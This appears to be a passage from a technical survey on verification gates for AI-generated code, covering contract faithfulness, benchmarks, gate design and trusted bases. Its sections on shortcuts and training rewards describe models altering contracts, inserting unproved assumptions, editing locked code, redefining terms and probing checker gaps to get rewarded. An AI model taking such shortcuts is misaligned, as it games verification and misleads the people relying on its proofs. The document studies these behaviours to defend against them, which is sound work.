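Xie and colleagues also use VeriContest to test contract writing by itself. A model reads a problem in English and gets one attempt to write the precondition and postcondition in Verus. GPT-5.5 got 57.2% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.2%, although both could write working Rust for over 95% of the same problems. Verus syntax errors made up 72% of GPT-5.5's failures and 49% of Claude's. The verifier rejects these immediately, so they do no harm when it is used as a gate. Among the contracts without syntax errors, about 17% of GPT-5.5's and 58% of Claude's were wrong.

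Agarwal and colleagues let models run Verus, test a contract on sample cases and revise it before submitting. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of 581 contracts right, other leading models got between 51% and 58%, and open models got between 21% and 26%. On VeriContest, which allowed a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22.6%. The two benchmarks use different problems, so the comparison is rough, but feedback seems to help with contracts as it does with annotations. All these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, which did so well at proofs, and current models would probably do better at contracts too.

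One VeriContest problem, which asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, shows why the errors matter for a gate. When Xie and colleagues had models write the contract, code and proof together, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a correct binary search but proved only one postcondition, that the result has two entries. GPT-5.5 wrote a much fuller contract, requiring the array to be sorted and the returned positions to hold the number, but its proof had a gap and Verus rejected the program. A gate based only on the verifier's verdict would accept Claude's program and reject GPT-5.5's, favouring the weaker contract.

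### Contracts that describe the code

A model that can see the code may write a contract for what the code does instead of what the user asked for. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 1,403 C programs that people wrote for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. For each program, the models received the problem description and the code, without being told whether the code was right, and were asked for a contract.

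A good contract should make verification fail when the program is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that wrong programs sometimes verified anyway, because the contract was either too weak or what they call "misled". Suppose the code returns the smallest number in a list when the problem asks for the largest. A weak contract might require only that the result is in the list, which is true of both numbers. A misled contract would require that no number in the list is smaller than the result, which specifies the buggy behavior.

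With correct programs, adding the problem description to the code did not make the contracts more likely to verify, as one would expect if the models were working mainly from the code. A contract copied from the code tends to verify whether the code is right or wrong.

An ordinary repair loop encourages weak contracts, because it stops as soon as the verifier accepts, and weakening the contract is one way to get there. Wang and colleagues built a workflow in which the model first works out the contract from the description alone. A second model then judges each version and can end the loop if the contract looks right, even if the proof has failed. This did not eliminate weak contracts. The formal contracts also distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones less well than HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about the program in plain English and proves nothing.

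Training can create the same pressure. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, rewarded small models for writing Dafny contracts that verified. The pass rate rose while the contracts got worse, because the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and kept trivial ones. Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. Dafny has to prove two formulas:

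- Pre(reference) ⇒ Pre(new)
- Pre(reference) ⇒ (Post(new) ⇒ Post(reference))

The new precondition must therefore allow every input that the reference allows, and for those inputs the new postcondition must guarantee everything that the reference guarantees. "The result is at least 0" fails because it does not imply that the result is the largest number. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate. New code, however, has no reference contract. In this experiment the references came from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so "at least as strong" only means at least as strong as that model's contracts.

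### Real bug reports

Unlike contest problems, which come with careful descriptions, bug reports are often vague and may involve several parts of a large program. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. For each issue, models with access to the official fix and the tests wrote a formal specification, code that meets it, and a proof.

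In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, code that returned an enormous box would verify.

Ma and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 resolve the issues without seeing the official fixes. When a task involved a specification, they repeated it with the verifiers Nagini, Lean, and Velvet, which is built on Lean.

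| What the model had | Issues resolved, by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and the places to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

The model did no better when it wrote its own specification. Giving it a correct one raised the average by about 10 points, to 95.1%, and only about 3 of those points can come from learning which functions to change. The proofs added little difficulty. When Ma and colleagues also required the code to verify and to match the submitted patch, the averages fell by less than one point with either specification.

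To see what was wrong with the model's specifications, they judged them on five properties:

- Admissible: the precondition excludes no input that the corrected code should handle.
- Sound: the intended behaviour satisfies the contract, so right code can verify.
- Complete: no buggy code can verify.
- Sound axioms: every assumption about existing functions is true, and none describes code that the fix changes.
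- Faithful: the specification covers all the behaviour that the issue asks for.

(Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round, so a weak contract is unsound in their paper and incomplete in this one.)

The model received only the issue and the code, and had to write both a specification and code that met it. Three language models then checked the specifications for violations of each property. On average, 56% of the specifications passed, ranging from 46% in Nagini to 61% in Lean. Faithfulness failed in 42.5% of cases and soundness in 13.1%, while no other property failed in more than 4%. The typical specification was right about the functions it covered but left others out, so a proof puts no limits on what the omitted functions do.

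These percentages depend on how accurate the auditors are. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, a model judging contracts missed 26% of the failures that tests caught. Ma and colleagues' auditors could also run trial programs through the verifier, so they probably missed fewer, but the true pass rate may still be below 56%.

The model's specification failed the audit 92% of the time when its patch did not resolve the issue, and 51% of the time when the patch did. Bad specifications may lead to bad patches, but a difficult issue could also cause both. The 51% is perhaps more important for a gate, because about half of the successful patches came with a specification that was wrong or incomplete.

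The hidden tests were also incomplete. For every patch that passed them, an auditor looked for an input on which the patch and the official fix behaved differently. This lowered the unaided score from 85.0% to 58.2%. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report this share as 26.8%, which is actually the drop in percentage points across all 500 issues. Some of the overturned patches may not have bugs, since an issue can leave open how the program should behave on some inputs.

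When given a correct specification in structured English instead, the model passed the tests on 97.8% of issues, more than with a formal specification, but only 80.0% passed the audit. With a formal specification, about 94% of the patches both passed the tests and had code that verified. The comparison somewhat favours the formal version, because a proof covers only what the specification mentions, while the auditor could count any difference from the official fix against a patch.

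### Running the contract on examples

The most direct way to test a postcondition is to try some outputs and see which ones satisfy it. For the maximum function, the input [5, 3, 7] with the output 0 is enough to expose the weak postcondition.

Xie and colleagues automate this with a tool called Post2Exe, which translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. They generate wrong outputs, a median of 2,610 per problem, by running deliberately broken versions of the code and by altering correct outputs. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest after experts had reviewed the specifications. One, for the problem about first and last positions, accepted the wrong answer [−9, −8].

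Post2Exe can't translate 15% of the postconditions, sometimes because they contain a "for all" with no upper limit. On LeetCode, the share rises from 5% for easy problems to 18% for hard ones, so the check is least available for the problems where mistakes are most likely.

Testing a contract also requires knowing which outputs are right. A benchmark has a trusted solution to supply them, but new code doesn't, and using the model's own program would only confirm the model's mistakes. The choice of inputs matters too. Agarwal and colleagues used "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants wrote to break one another's programs. The hacks exposed faulty contracts that the official tests missed, and the more tests they used, the fewer contracts passed.

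A verifier can use ordinary tests to check a contract without running the program, because a proof about a call depends only on the called procedure's contract, as in the `set_x` example. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, do this by having Dafny prove the assertions in a test. One test searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 0 and asserts that the result is −1. Dafny can prove this only if the postcondition rules out every other result. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that also allowed results below −1, so Dafny verified the code but could not verify the tests.

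To catch overly strong contracts, Faria and colleagues use assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. Searching the same array for 3 may return position 0 or position 3, because the request was for any position that holds the number. If Dafny can prove that the result is 0, the contract is too strong because it requires the first occurrence.

On 110 small Dafny programs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 working in parallel wrote contracts that were logically equivalent to the experts' in 106 cases (96.4%). Three of the other four contracts had too loose a precondition, and the fourth had too strong a postcondition. Claude corrected all four after Faria and colleagues added assertions that should fail. This is far better than the results on VeriContest, but the task was much easier. The programs were simple, the models could read both the code and the tests, and the code was correct, so a contract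 copied from it would be correct too.

The method also depends on who writes the tests. If a model misreads the request and then writes the tests itself, they will probably contain the same misreading.

### Buggy versions and mutants

When the task is to fix a bug, the unfixed code serves as a known wrong program. While building SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues ran the verifier on each unfixed version and discarded any specification that the unfixed code satisfied. They also created "mutants" of the correct code by changing one operator at a time, such as replacing < with ≤, and required most of them to fail verification. If a mutant that behaves differently still verifies, the specification is too weak to distinguish it from the correct code.

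Neither check detects the most common fault in the model's own specifications, which is that they leave out some functions. The specifications seldom failed on completeness, so they usually rejected buggy versions of the functions they covered. But mutating one function doesn't test whether the specification covers another.

A contract that describes a bug can also pass the mutation check. For example, the code that returns the smallest number instead of the largest might have the contract that no number in the list is smaller than the result. Changing the comparison in the code breaks the proof, so the contract looks precise. But the check shows only that the contract closely fits this code, which is useful if somebody already knows the code is right.

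A failed proof also doesn't necessarily mean that the contract rules out the mutant's behaviour. The verifier may have rejected the mutant because the loop invariant no longer fits the altered code, or because the prover ran out of time. Counting every rejection as a success therefore makes the contract look stronger than it is.

### Two readings of the same request

A careless misreading is less likely if two people read a request separately and write equivalent contracts. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tries this with language models on the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or body-mass index. One agent turns the criteria into a Dafny predicate. A second agent reads the same text without seeing the first agent's limits and writes a method that decides whether a patient qualifies. Dafny then tries to prove that the method always gives the same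 answer as the predicate.

When both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, they agreed on 59.3% of the documents that Maji could evaluate. Other pairings agreed on between 14.3% and 53.0%. Agreement fell quickly as the criteria became more complex. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, it was 79% for documents with one to three conditions, 53% for four to seven, and 15% for eight or more, although only 13 documents had that many.

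Some of the disagreement came from the experiment's design. Maji told one agent to read the text literally and the other to work out what the doctors meant, and neither could revise its answer. The models were also small or old. Stronger models with the same instructions might agree more often, but the newest pair tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed on only 34.4%.

Agreement between the agents is meaningful only if they are independent. In an earlier version, Maji gave both agents the same list of facts extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 documents at the first attempt, and the mutation check found nothing wrong, because both agents had started from the same reading of the text. In the later version, one agent bypassed the separation by writing a method that called the other agent's predicate, which made the proof trivial. Maji found this by searching for the predicate's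 name, but that search would miss a less obvious shortcut.

Even genuine agreement doesn't show that the contract is right, since two models may misread a sentence in the same way. Maji's design can also miss omissions, because the method receives only the variables that appear in the predicate. If the first agent overlooks a limit on blood pressure, the second has no blood-pressure variable to test, and the two can still agree. Omission was the main fault in SWE-Proof, so a gate using this design would need to let the second agent choose its own variables. Disagreement is more informative, because it marks a request that a person should look at.

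### Reading the contract

That person would have less to read than someone reviewing the whole program and its proof, but perhaps not much less than someone reviewing only the code. In VeriContest, the median contract has 26 lines and the median program has 33. Kleppmann's hope that proofs will let people skip code review is more plausible for programs whose purpose is much simpler to state than their code.

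Contracts are also easy to misread. In one VeriContest problem, the program must find how many large and small burgers use up a given number of tomato and cheese slices exactly, or return an empty list if that's impossible. The original postcondition was that if the result has two entries, a solution exists. Without the converse, it allowed an empty list even when there was a solution. Two formal methods experts reviewed it and at first disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" fixed it.

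## What a verification gate must fix, forbid and recheck

A contract offers no protection if the model can change it while working on the proof, even if the original contract captured the whole request. A gate that only runs the verifier on whatever the model submits has this weakness, because the model controls the contract, the code and the proof. A safer gate locks part of the submission, rejects certain kinds of proof step, and runs the verifier itself.

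### The procedure

Before the model starts, a person approves the task: the contract, any code that must stay as it is, and any assumptions the proof may use. The gate then handles each submission like this:

```
gate(task, submission):
    if submission disputes the contract or requests a new assumption:
        return REFER
    if submission changes the contract or any locked code:
        return REJECT
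    copy = fresh copy of task + permitted edits from submission
    run a fixed version of the verifier on all of copy
    if it reports an error, a timeout or a skipped part:
        return REJECT
    if copy uses an assumption that task does not allow:
        return REJECT
    return ACCEPT, and build the program from copy
```

The task determines what the model may edit. In annotation repair the code is locked too, while a model writing a new program may fill in the function bodies. After a rejection, the model gets the reason and can try again.

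REFER sends the case to a person, for example when a model has found that the contract is impossible to satisfy, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the false lemma in Atmosphere, or when it needs a fact about a library that nobody has verified. The person decides whether to allow a change that the submission openly flags, but the gate rejects a submission that makes the same change silently.

The gate uses a fresh copy because the model may have altered a library file or the verifier's settings in its own workspace. The Lean-backed run also kept its official checks separate from the agents' scratch copies. The gate keeps the verifier at a fixed version because an update can break an unchanged proof.

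A gate can protect the locked text by comparing it with the original or by restoring it. *Vero* restores it. The agent may write only between certain markers, and everything outside them reverts to the original before grading. This stops an agent from weakening a specification, redefining a helper function or deleting something it was supposed to prove, without anyone having to detect the attempt. Restoring is harder when annotations belong in many places, such as inside nested loops. Most systems for Dafny therefore let the model rewrite the whole file, so they have to compare the locked text with the original afterwards.

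### Why exit code zero is not enough

Many automated pipelines check only that a command-line program finishes with exit code zero, which signals success. For a verifier, exit code zero means only that it found no errors in the file it received. That file may contain an easier contract than the original or a statement that the verifier accepted without proof.

Verification languages allow such statements because a verified program still has to run on hardware and call libraries that nobody has verified, so its author must be able to state what they do. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) describe in *TLA-Verus* how Verus reports no errors when a model uses the same features inside a proof, even though the proof has assumed what it was supposed to establish. Lean has the same problem, since it will compile a file in which a placeholder stands in for a missing proof or the author has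 declared a new axiom.

### Shortcuts and the checks that catch them

| Shortcut | What the model gains | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the contract | An easier goal | Compare every clause with the original |
| Changing locked code | A program that is easier to prove correct | Strip the annotations and compare what is left |
| Assuming a fact instead of proving it | Any goal at all | Reject assumptions that the original did not contain, or list the axioms behind each theorem |
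| Excluding code from verification | Fewer obligations | Reject new exclusions |
| Writing code that never finishes | Any postcondition counts as met | Require a termination measure |
| Changing what the contract's terms mean | An easier goal with the same wording | Lock the definitions too |
| Proving one function and running another | A proof about code that nobody runs | Check that the program runs the verified function |

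*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) reports that models cheated most often by changing the contract. The paper describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that generates training data for Verus. In one example, a model turned a lemma's postconditions into preconditions, so anyone using the lemma first had to prove the facts it was meant to prove. VeruSyn computes a fingerprint of each function's specification before and after the model's work and discards the program if any fingerprint has changed.

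*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares parsed clauses, since comparing raw text would also reject harmless edits. A model may therefore reformat the file, rename a local variable or reorder independent clauses. It may also add an assertion inside a function body, since that is part of the proof. It may not add a precondition, because that would shrink the set of inputs the function must handle.

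DafnyPro does the same for code with a diff-checker, which uses Dafny's own parser to find and remove the annotations that the model added. If the rest differs from the original program, DafnyPro discards the attempt without running the verifier. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a program sets *b* to *a* + 1 before a loop, and the model changed this to *b* = *a* while adding the invariant *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *n*. The edit makes the invariant easier to establish, because the original line would set *b* to *n* + 1 when *a* equals *n*, but any resulting proof is about a different program. Banerjee and colleagues report that DafnyBench's original checker missed some changes of this kind, which inflated the early scores.

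The original file may contain legitimate assumptions, so Strelbytska and colleagues reject only new ones. Their checks also cover assumptions that a model has renamed or wrapped in a macro, which make the proof appear free of assumptions.

Lean makes this easier because it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. *Vero* accepts a theorem only if it depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which underlie most ordinary mathematics in Lean. The check rejected 368 results, 232 of them in four repositories where the specifications range over large but finite sets of values. *Vero* describes a typical case in which the claim was true and the agent had used a legitimate Lean command to go through all the values, but the kernel had not checked the result. Rejecting such a proof is right if the gate is meant to guarantee that the kernel has checked every proof.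 The rejection isn't evidence that the agent tried to deceive anyone, and a team that trusts Lean's compiler might choose to allow such proofs.

### How often models take shortcuts

| Study | Models | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Cheating when no checker was available | 14%, 7% and 2% of tasks |
| Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | Open models in 15 configurations | Changed code or assertions | 9–63% on older C programs, 18–73% on newer ones |
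| Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, before training | Failed the check for altered contracts and unproved assumptions | 10–45% of submissions |

These rates are hard to compare because the studies gave the models different tools and counted different things. The highest rate in the table is for Qwen3-32B without a reasoning step, which changed the code or the assertions in 73% of its answers. With reasoning, that fell to 18% on the same programs.

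Many of the changes that Xu and colleagues counted were not attempts to cheat. One model replaced a global variable with a macro, probably out of habit, and the program behaved as before. A gate should still reject this kind of edit, because it can't easily distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones and another attempt takes little effort.

The changes also distort comparisons between models. When Xu and colleagues excluded altered programs, measured success fell by about a fifth. Among the nine configurations without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best first-attempt score on the older programs, at 37.0%. After the exclusion, it scored 23.2% and dropped to fourth.

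Yang and colleagues found that their checker also sometimes rejected correct proofs. A team that uses a strict gate therefore needs a way for programmers to appeal rejections, or they will look for ways around the gate.

None of these studies tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, so current rates may be quite different.

### Who runs the gate, and when a person decides

An agent with administrator rights on its machine could skip all these checks and merge its own work. Strelbytska and colleagues prevent this by giving the prover, the reviewer and the gatekeeper separate accounts. The prover is a model that writes proofs, and the reviewer is another model session that starts without the prover's history. The gatekeeper is a set of ordinary scripts. Only its account can merge, and it does so when the mechanical checks and the reviewer have both accepted the latest version.

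The gatekeeper also records every check, review and merge in a signed log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting an entry would leave a visible break. The prover can read the log but can't write to it, so it can't approve its own work.

The reviewer's most important job is to test claims that a property can't be proved, since a prover may make such a claim instead of completing a hard proof. In one case, the property was that a network of computers never has two leaders in the same election term. The prover reported that this was false and gave a ten-step sequence of events that ended with two leaders. The reviewer retraced the sequence and found the first step impossible because it required a set of messages to have two different values at once. The prover was sent back to work and proved the property in one more round.

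The proof was vacuous, however, because a similar contradiction elsewhere in the specification prevented any computer in a network of two or more from even becoming a candidate, so there could never be two leaders. The proof was valid, the specification was unaltered and no assumption was hidden, so the checks in the pseudocode would have accepted it. The reviewer exposed the defect, but someone who knows how elections should work still has to repair the specification. Strelbytska and colleagues say that their pipeline cannot reliably distinguish a false statement from a true one that is too hard to prove, so any claim that survives the reviewer should go to a person.

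### When the verdict is the training reward

Developers can also train models by rewarding them for programs that verify. Shortcuts then become a more serious problem, because training reinforces any that work. The VeruSyn paper reports that without filtering, models took shortcuts more and more often as training went on.

Tan's 2026 thesis shows that blocking the obvious shortcuts is not enough. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny programming tasks, each with a contract and an empty function body. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, but 0 if the model had changed the contract or used a known way to switch off verification.

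The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, that peak means between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read the model's output for five of the tasks and found two kinds of "specification hacking".

In one task, the only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, as in the example of the maximum function, and the model returned 0. In another, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the model called the function of that name already in the file, which computed *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1.

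Both programs would pass the gate, since the contracts were intact and the proofs were real. The program that returns 0 is still wrong. Calling the existing function gives a correct program and might be good practice in a real project, but it is a problem in training because the model gets the full reward without learning to write the algorithm.

An automatic check of the contracts would catch some of these tasks. Vempaty and colleagues list one check for missing postconditions, another for trivially true ones, and a model to detect other forms of cheating. The postcondition "The result is at least 0" could pass the first two checks because it rules out some results, such as −1.

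Tan instead had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the contract matched the request, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Only 1,149 passed. Training on these was much harder, and the average reward reached 0.247 before falling to 0.097.

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters and up to four attempts per task, did better, verifying 31.1% of held-out tasks at the end of training, up from 5.4% before it. The thesis's headline figures, "from 9.7% to 31.1%", compare the small model's final reward with the large model's final success rate, so they don't measure the effect of feedback alone. The large model learned little about repair, since 87 of the 90 successes in a sample of held-out runs came at the first attempt.

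### Rewards computed outside the model's reach

Ma, Zhang and colleagues designed a reward that is lower for cheating than for failing. Their model has up to 20 turns in which it can run the verifier, execute the program, check its own submission for violations, and submit. The training environment keeps the original contract and its own record of what the verifier returned. It computes the reward from that record, so the model gains nothing by claiming a proof succeeded.

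The reward gives partial credit. For each category *c* of obligation, such as postconditions or safety checks, let *N* be the number that the task requires and *e* the number of failures. The score for the category is

*r* = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*

and Ω is the weighted average of these scores. The environment fixes every *N* before the model starts. Otherwise a model could raise its score by adding obligations that are easy to meet, such as the loop invariant "true". The total reward is Ω, plus 2 for a complete and honest proof, minus 1 if the model altered the contract, and minus 3 if it assumed something it should have proved.

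Suppose a task has two postconditions with weight 1 and four safety checks with weight 0.5. An honest attempt that fails one of each gets Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5, or about 0.58. It would compare with other submissions as follows:

| Submission | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete proof with the original contract | 3 |
| Honest attempt with two failures | 0.58 |
| Complete proof of an altered contract | 0 |
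| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Complete "proof" that uses a forbidden assumption | −2 |

Training with partial credit raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench programs when it had to write both code and proof. These figures count only submissions that passed the verifier and the checks for cheating. The same training with a reward of 1 for an honest proof and 0 for anything else reached 71.0%, so most of the gain came from partial credit. When every attempt at a task fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from. On annotation repair alone, the two rewards produced much closer scores, 76.7% and 75.2%.

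On the Python issues of SWE-Proof, the model's success rate on 109 held-out tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. These results are somewhat inflated, because Ma, Zhang and colleagues report the version of the model that did best on those same tasks. The proofs also cover a separate Python model of the behaviour, not the repository's own code. When the agent also had to fix the repository, it resolved 72.5% of the issues at best, up from 59.6%.

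On DafnyBench, the share of submissions that failed the check for cheating fell during training for models of every size, to near zero for the largest. The results show that a model can learn to verify more programs while altering fewer contracts. The researchers did not report a run without the penalties, so we can't tell how much the penalties reduced cheating.

### Is the list of shortcuts ever complete?

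Every gate of this kind relies on somebody having anticipated the shortcuts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to only one of their two checks. The contract comparison has a known right answer, since the submitted contract either matches the original or doesn't. The search for unproved assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it misses any that aren't on the list.

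One of their training runs shows why this matters. The model found that the contract was impossible to satisfy, then filled the gap with an assumption, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved. After the environment imposed the penalty, the model's next turn openly discussed whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. A model under this kind of pressure searches for gaps in the list. This model also had no way to report that the task was impossible, which REFER would provide.

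Some loopholes are best closed in the verifier. VeruSyn's models used endless loops to get unproved claims accepted. Verus now requires a termination measure for every loop, so a gate no longer has to check for this trick.

A more general approach is to keep a short list of what is permitted instead of a list of what is forbidden. With Lean's kernel, the gate needs only a list of the three axioms it accepts. Barring an error in the kernel itself, any new way of slipping in an assumption shows up as an axiom that isn't on the list, and the gate rejects it. Checking also takes little compute, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out that kernel-checked results can therefore serve as training rewards.

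Locking the theorem statement prevents another group of shortcuts, but *Vero* found some that work despite both measures. In one, the theorem's wording was unchanged, but any specification written with ≤ became provable whatever the program computed, presumably because the agent had changed what ≤ meant for the values in question. In another, the agent proved a theorem about one function and made a different one run. Lean permits this so that programmers can reason about a simple version of a function and run a fast one, but it doesn't check that the two agree. *Vero* needed a separate check to catch this shortcut.

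The kernel therefore shortens the list considerably, but some items remain. They have less to do with faked proofs than with the link between the theorem, the terms it uses and the program that runs. Dafny and Verus have no such kernel, but a gate for them could apply the same principle by accepting only approved kinds of annotation, such as invariants, assertions and termination measures. This would reject some legitimate proofs that use unusual features, but a person could approve those features as needed.

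## What a successful proof does not cover

Even if the contract covers everything the user asked for and the gate accepts only genuine proofs, the program may still be too slow to use. It may call a library that doesn't meet the assumptions used in the proof. Translating the program from the verified language to the one that people run may introduce a bug. The prover and the compiler can have bugs too.

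### Running time and memory

Breen and colleagues checked whether programs that verify are also fast enough. They gave AxDafny 250 competition problems, each with a finished contract, and it had to write the code and the proof. They then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the competition's own tests, which limit time and memory. They report these results for the easy and medium problems:

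| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

As the proofs guaranteed, none of the 89 failures was a wrong answer, but 70% of the verified programs were too slow or used too much memory.

An ordinary contract doesn't cover running time, because a postcondition only relates the result to the input. The rules for generating VCs don't account for it either, since wp(*A*, *Q*) depends on whether *Q* is true when *A* finishes, however long that takes. Two functions that return the largest number in a list can therefore satisfy the same contract even if one is much slower. One might scan the list once and remember the largest number so far, while the other compares every number with all the others until it finds one that none of them exceeds. For a list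 of a million numbers, the scan needs about a million comparisons and the other method may need nearly a trillion.

On harder problems, a slow program is often easier to prove correct than a fast one, because it can follow the wording of the contract, while the proof of a fast program must show that its shortcut is valid. Breen and colleagues think their agents sometimes obtained a proof by writing a slower program.

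The starting value of a termination measure limits the number of passes through a loop, but that limit may be too high to be useful, because the model chooses the measure and the verifier accepts 2ⁿ as readily as *n*. A better way to limit running time is to add a counter that goes up with every step and a postcondition that limits its final value. The verifier can then prove the limit like any other fact about numbers, but it needs more invariants to do so.

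Even so, a counter measures steps, not seconds. Breen and colleagues' other explanation for the failures is that Dafny's sets and maps run more slowly in Python than Python's built-in ones, although the researchers sped some of them up. Their experiment doesn't show how many of the 83 timeouts came from slow algorithms and how many from slow translated code, so a team that cares about speed still has to run the verified program on large inputs.

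### Code that nobody verified

Most programs call libraries that nobody has verified, so the library contracts that a proof relies on are only assumptions, or axioms.

The Matplotlib fix in SWE-Proof calls an existing function that can either simplify a set of points or return them all. The proof assumes that, with simplification off, this function returns exactly the original points, in order. If the real function dropped a point, Lean would accept the same proof and the plot would still lose part of its histogram.

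Ma and colleagues look for false assumptions by running the real function on random inputs and on difficult inputs devised by an agent. An assumption goes back for revision if any input violates it or if the proof fails, since an assumption can be true but too weak to be useful. It needs to describe only the behavior that the proof relies on. Independent auditors, also language models, then run the real code to look again for inputs that violate the assumption.

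This process seems to work fairly well. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, the auditors rejected the assumptions in 5.0% of cases in Nagini, 0.8% in Lean and none in Velvet. But running a function on many inputs is testing, so this part of the guarantee is no stronger than the tests. The assumption can also become false when somebody updates the library.

### From the verified language to the one that runs

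In Dafny, unlike in Java, `a % b` is never negative, so `return a % b` meets the clock operation's contract and Dafny verifies it. Dafny's compiler accounts for this difference when it generates Java, but a model that translates the verified program without the compiler could easily copy the expression unchanged.

Lean and Dafny programs usually need translating if the rest of the project is in another language. Verus and Nagini largely avoid this step, because they check annotated Rust and Python that programmers can run once the annotations are removed. In SWE-Proof, the repository is in Python, so each verified program has a matching patch. Ma and colleagues compare the verified program with the repository's real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For Lean and Velvet, an agent first has to rewrite the verified program in Python so that they can run it. They call this version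 "the weakest link in the guarantee".

The risk is greater when an AI model starts from existing code and writes a formal model of it to use in proofs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In another case, the real system overwrote old votes, but the formal model kept them because it stored votes in a set. When leading AI models wrote formal models of existing code, the results scored near 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the code.

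Tolmach and Klaus would rather have a program do the translation by fixed rules. Somebody can then prove the rules correct one at a time, as was done for CompCert, a verified C compiler. Correcting a wrong rule fixes every program that used it, while correcting a model's translation fixes only one. Where that is too much work, they suggest running the original and the formal version on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mistakes with little effort, but it cannot prove that none remain.

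### Changes that a contract cannot express

Some coding tasks give a verifier nothing to prove. Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified. The average task in SWE-bench Pro requires changes to nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified. They built a verified version of 242 tasks with all three verifiers, and of two more with only some of them.

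The other 22 tasks, 8% of the total, failed with every verifier because the change had no effect that a precondition or postcondition could detect. Most only renamed or moved code, so the old and new versions return the same results and a contract about results can't distinguish them. The rest changed function signatures, internal data structures, or side effects that don't appear in the values a function receives and returns. In the original benchmark, for example, Ma and colleagues had to model by hand what happens when a program imports a module.

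These 22 tasks aren't the most worrying ones, because a compiler or an ordinary test can often check a rename. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes a larger gap. A database has a fairly clear mathematical description, but the quality of a user interface depends on guidelines, users' demands and taste. A team can verify particular properties of an interface, such as that a button is never off the screen, but no formula covers everything that makes it good. He therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

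### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verified program to meet its specification when it runs. For a Dafny program that runs as Python, it includes the VC generator, the SMT solver, the compiler from Dafny to Python, the Python interpreter, the operating system and the processor. A bug in the VC generator or the solver can make Dafny accept a false claim, and a bug in any of the other components can make a correctly verified program misbehave.

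A short kernel, like Lean's, shrinks the part that checks proofs but not the rest. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain platform Ethereum, lists what its readers must trust in a Lean verification of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open design for processors. The list includes:

- the official description of how a RISC-V processor behaves
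- the tools that carry this description and the Rust code under test into Lean
- the statements of the theorems, and any axioms they use
- Lean's runtime, if anyone runs a program written in Lean

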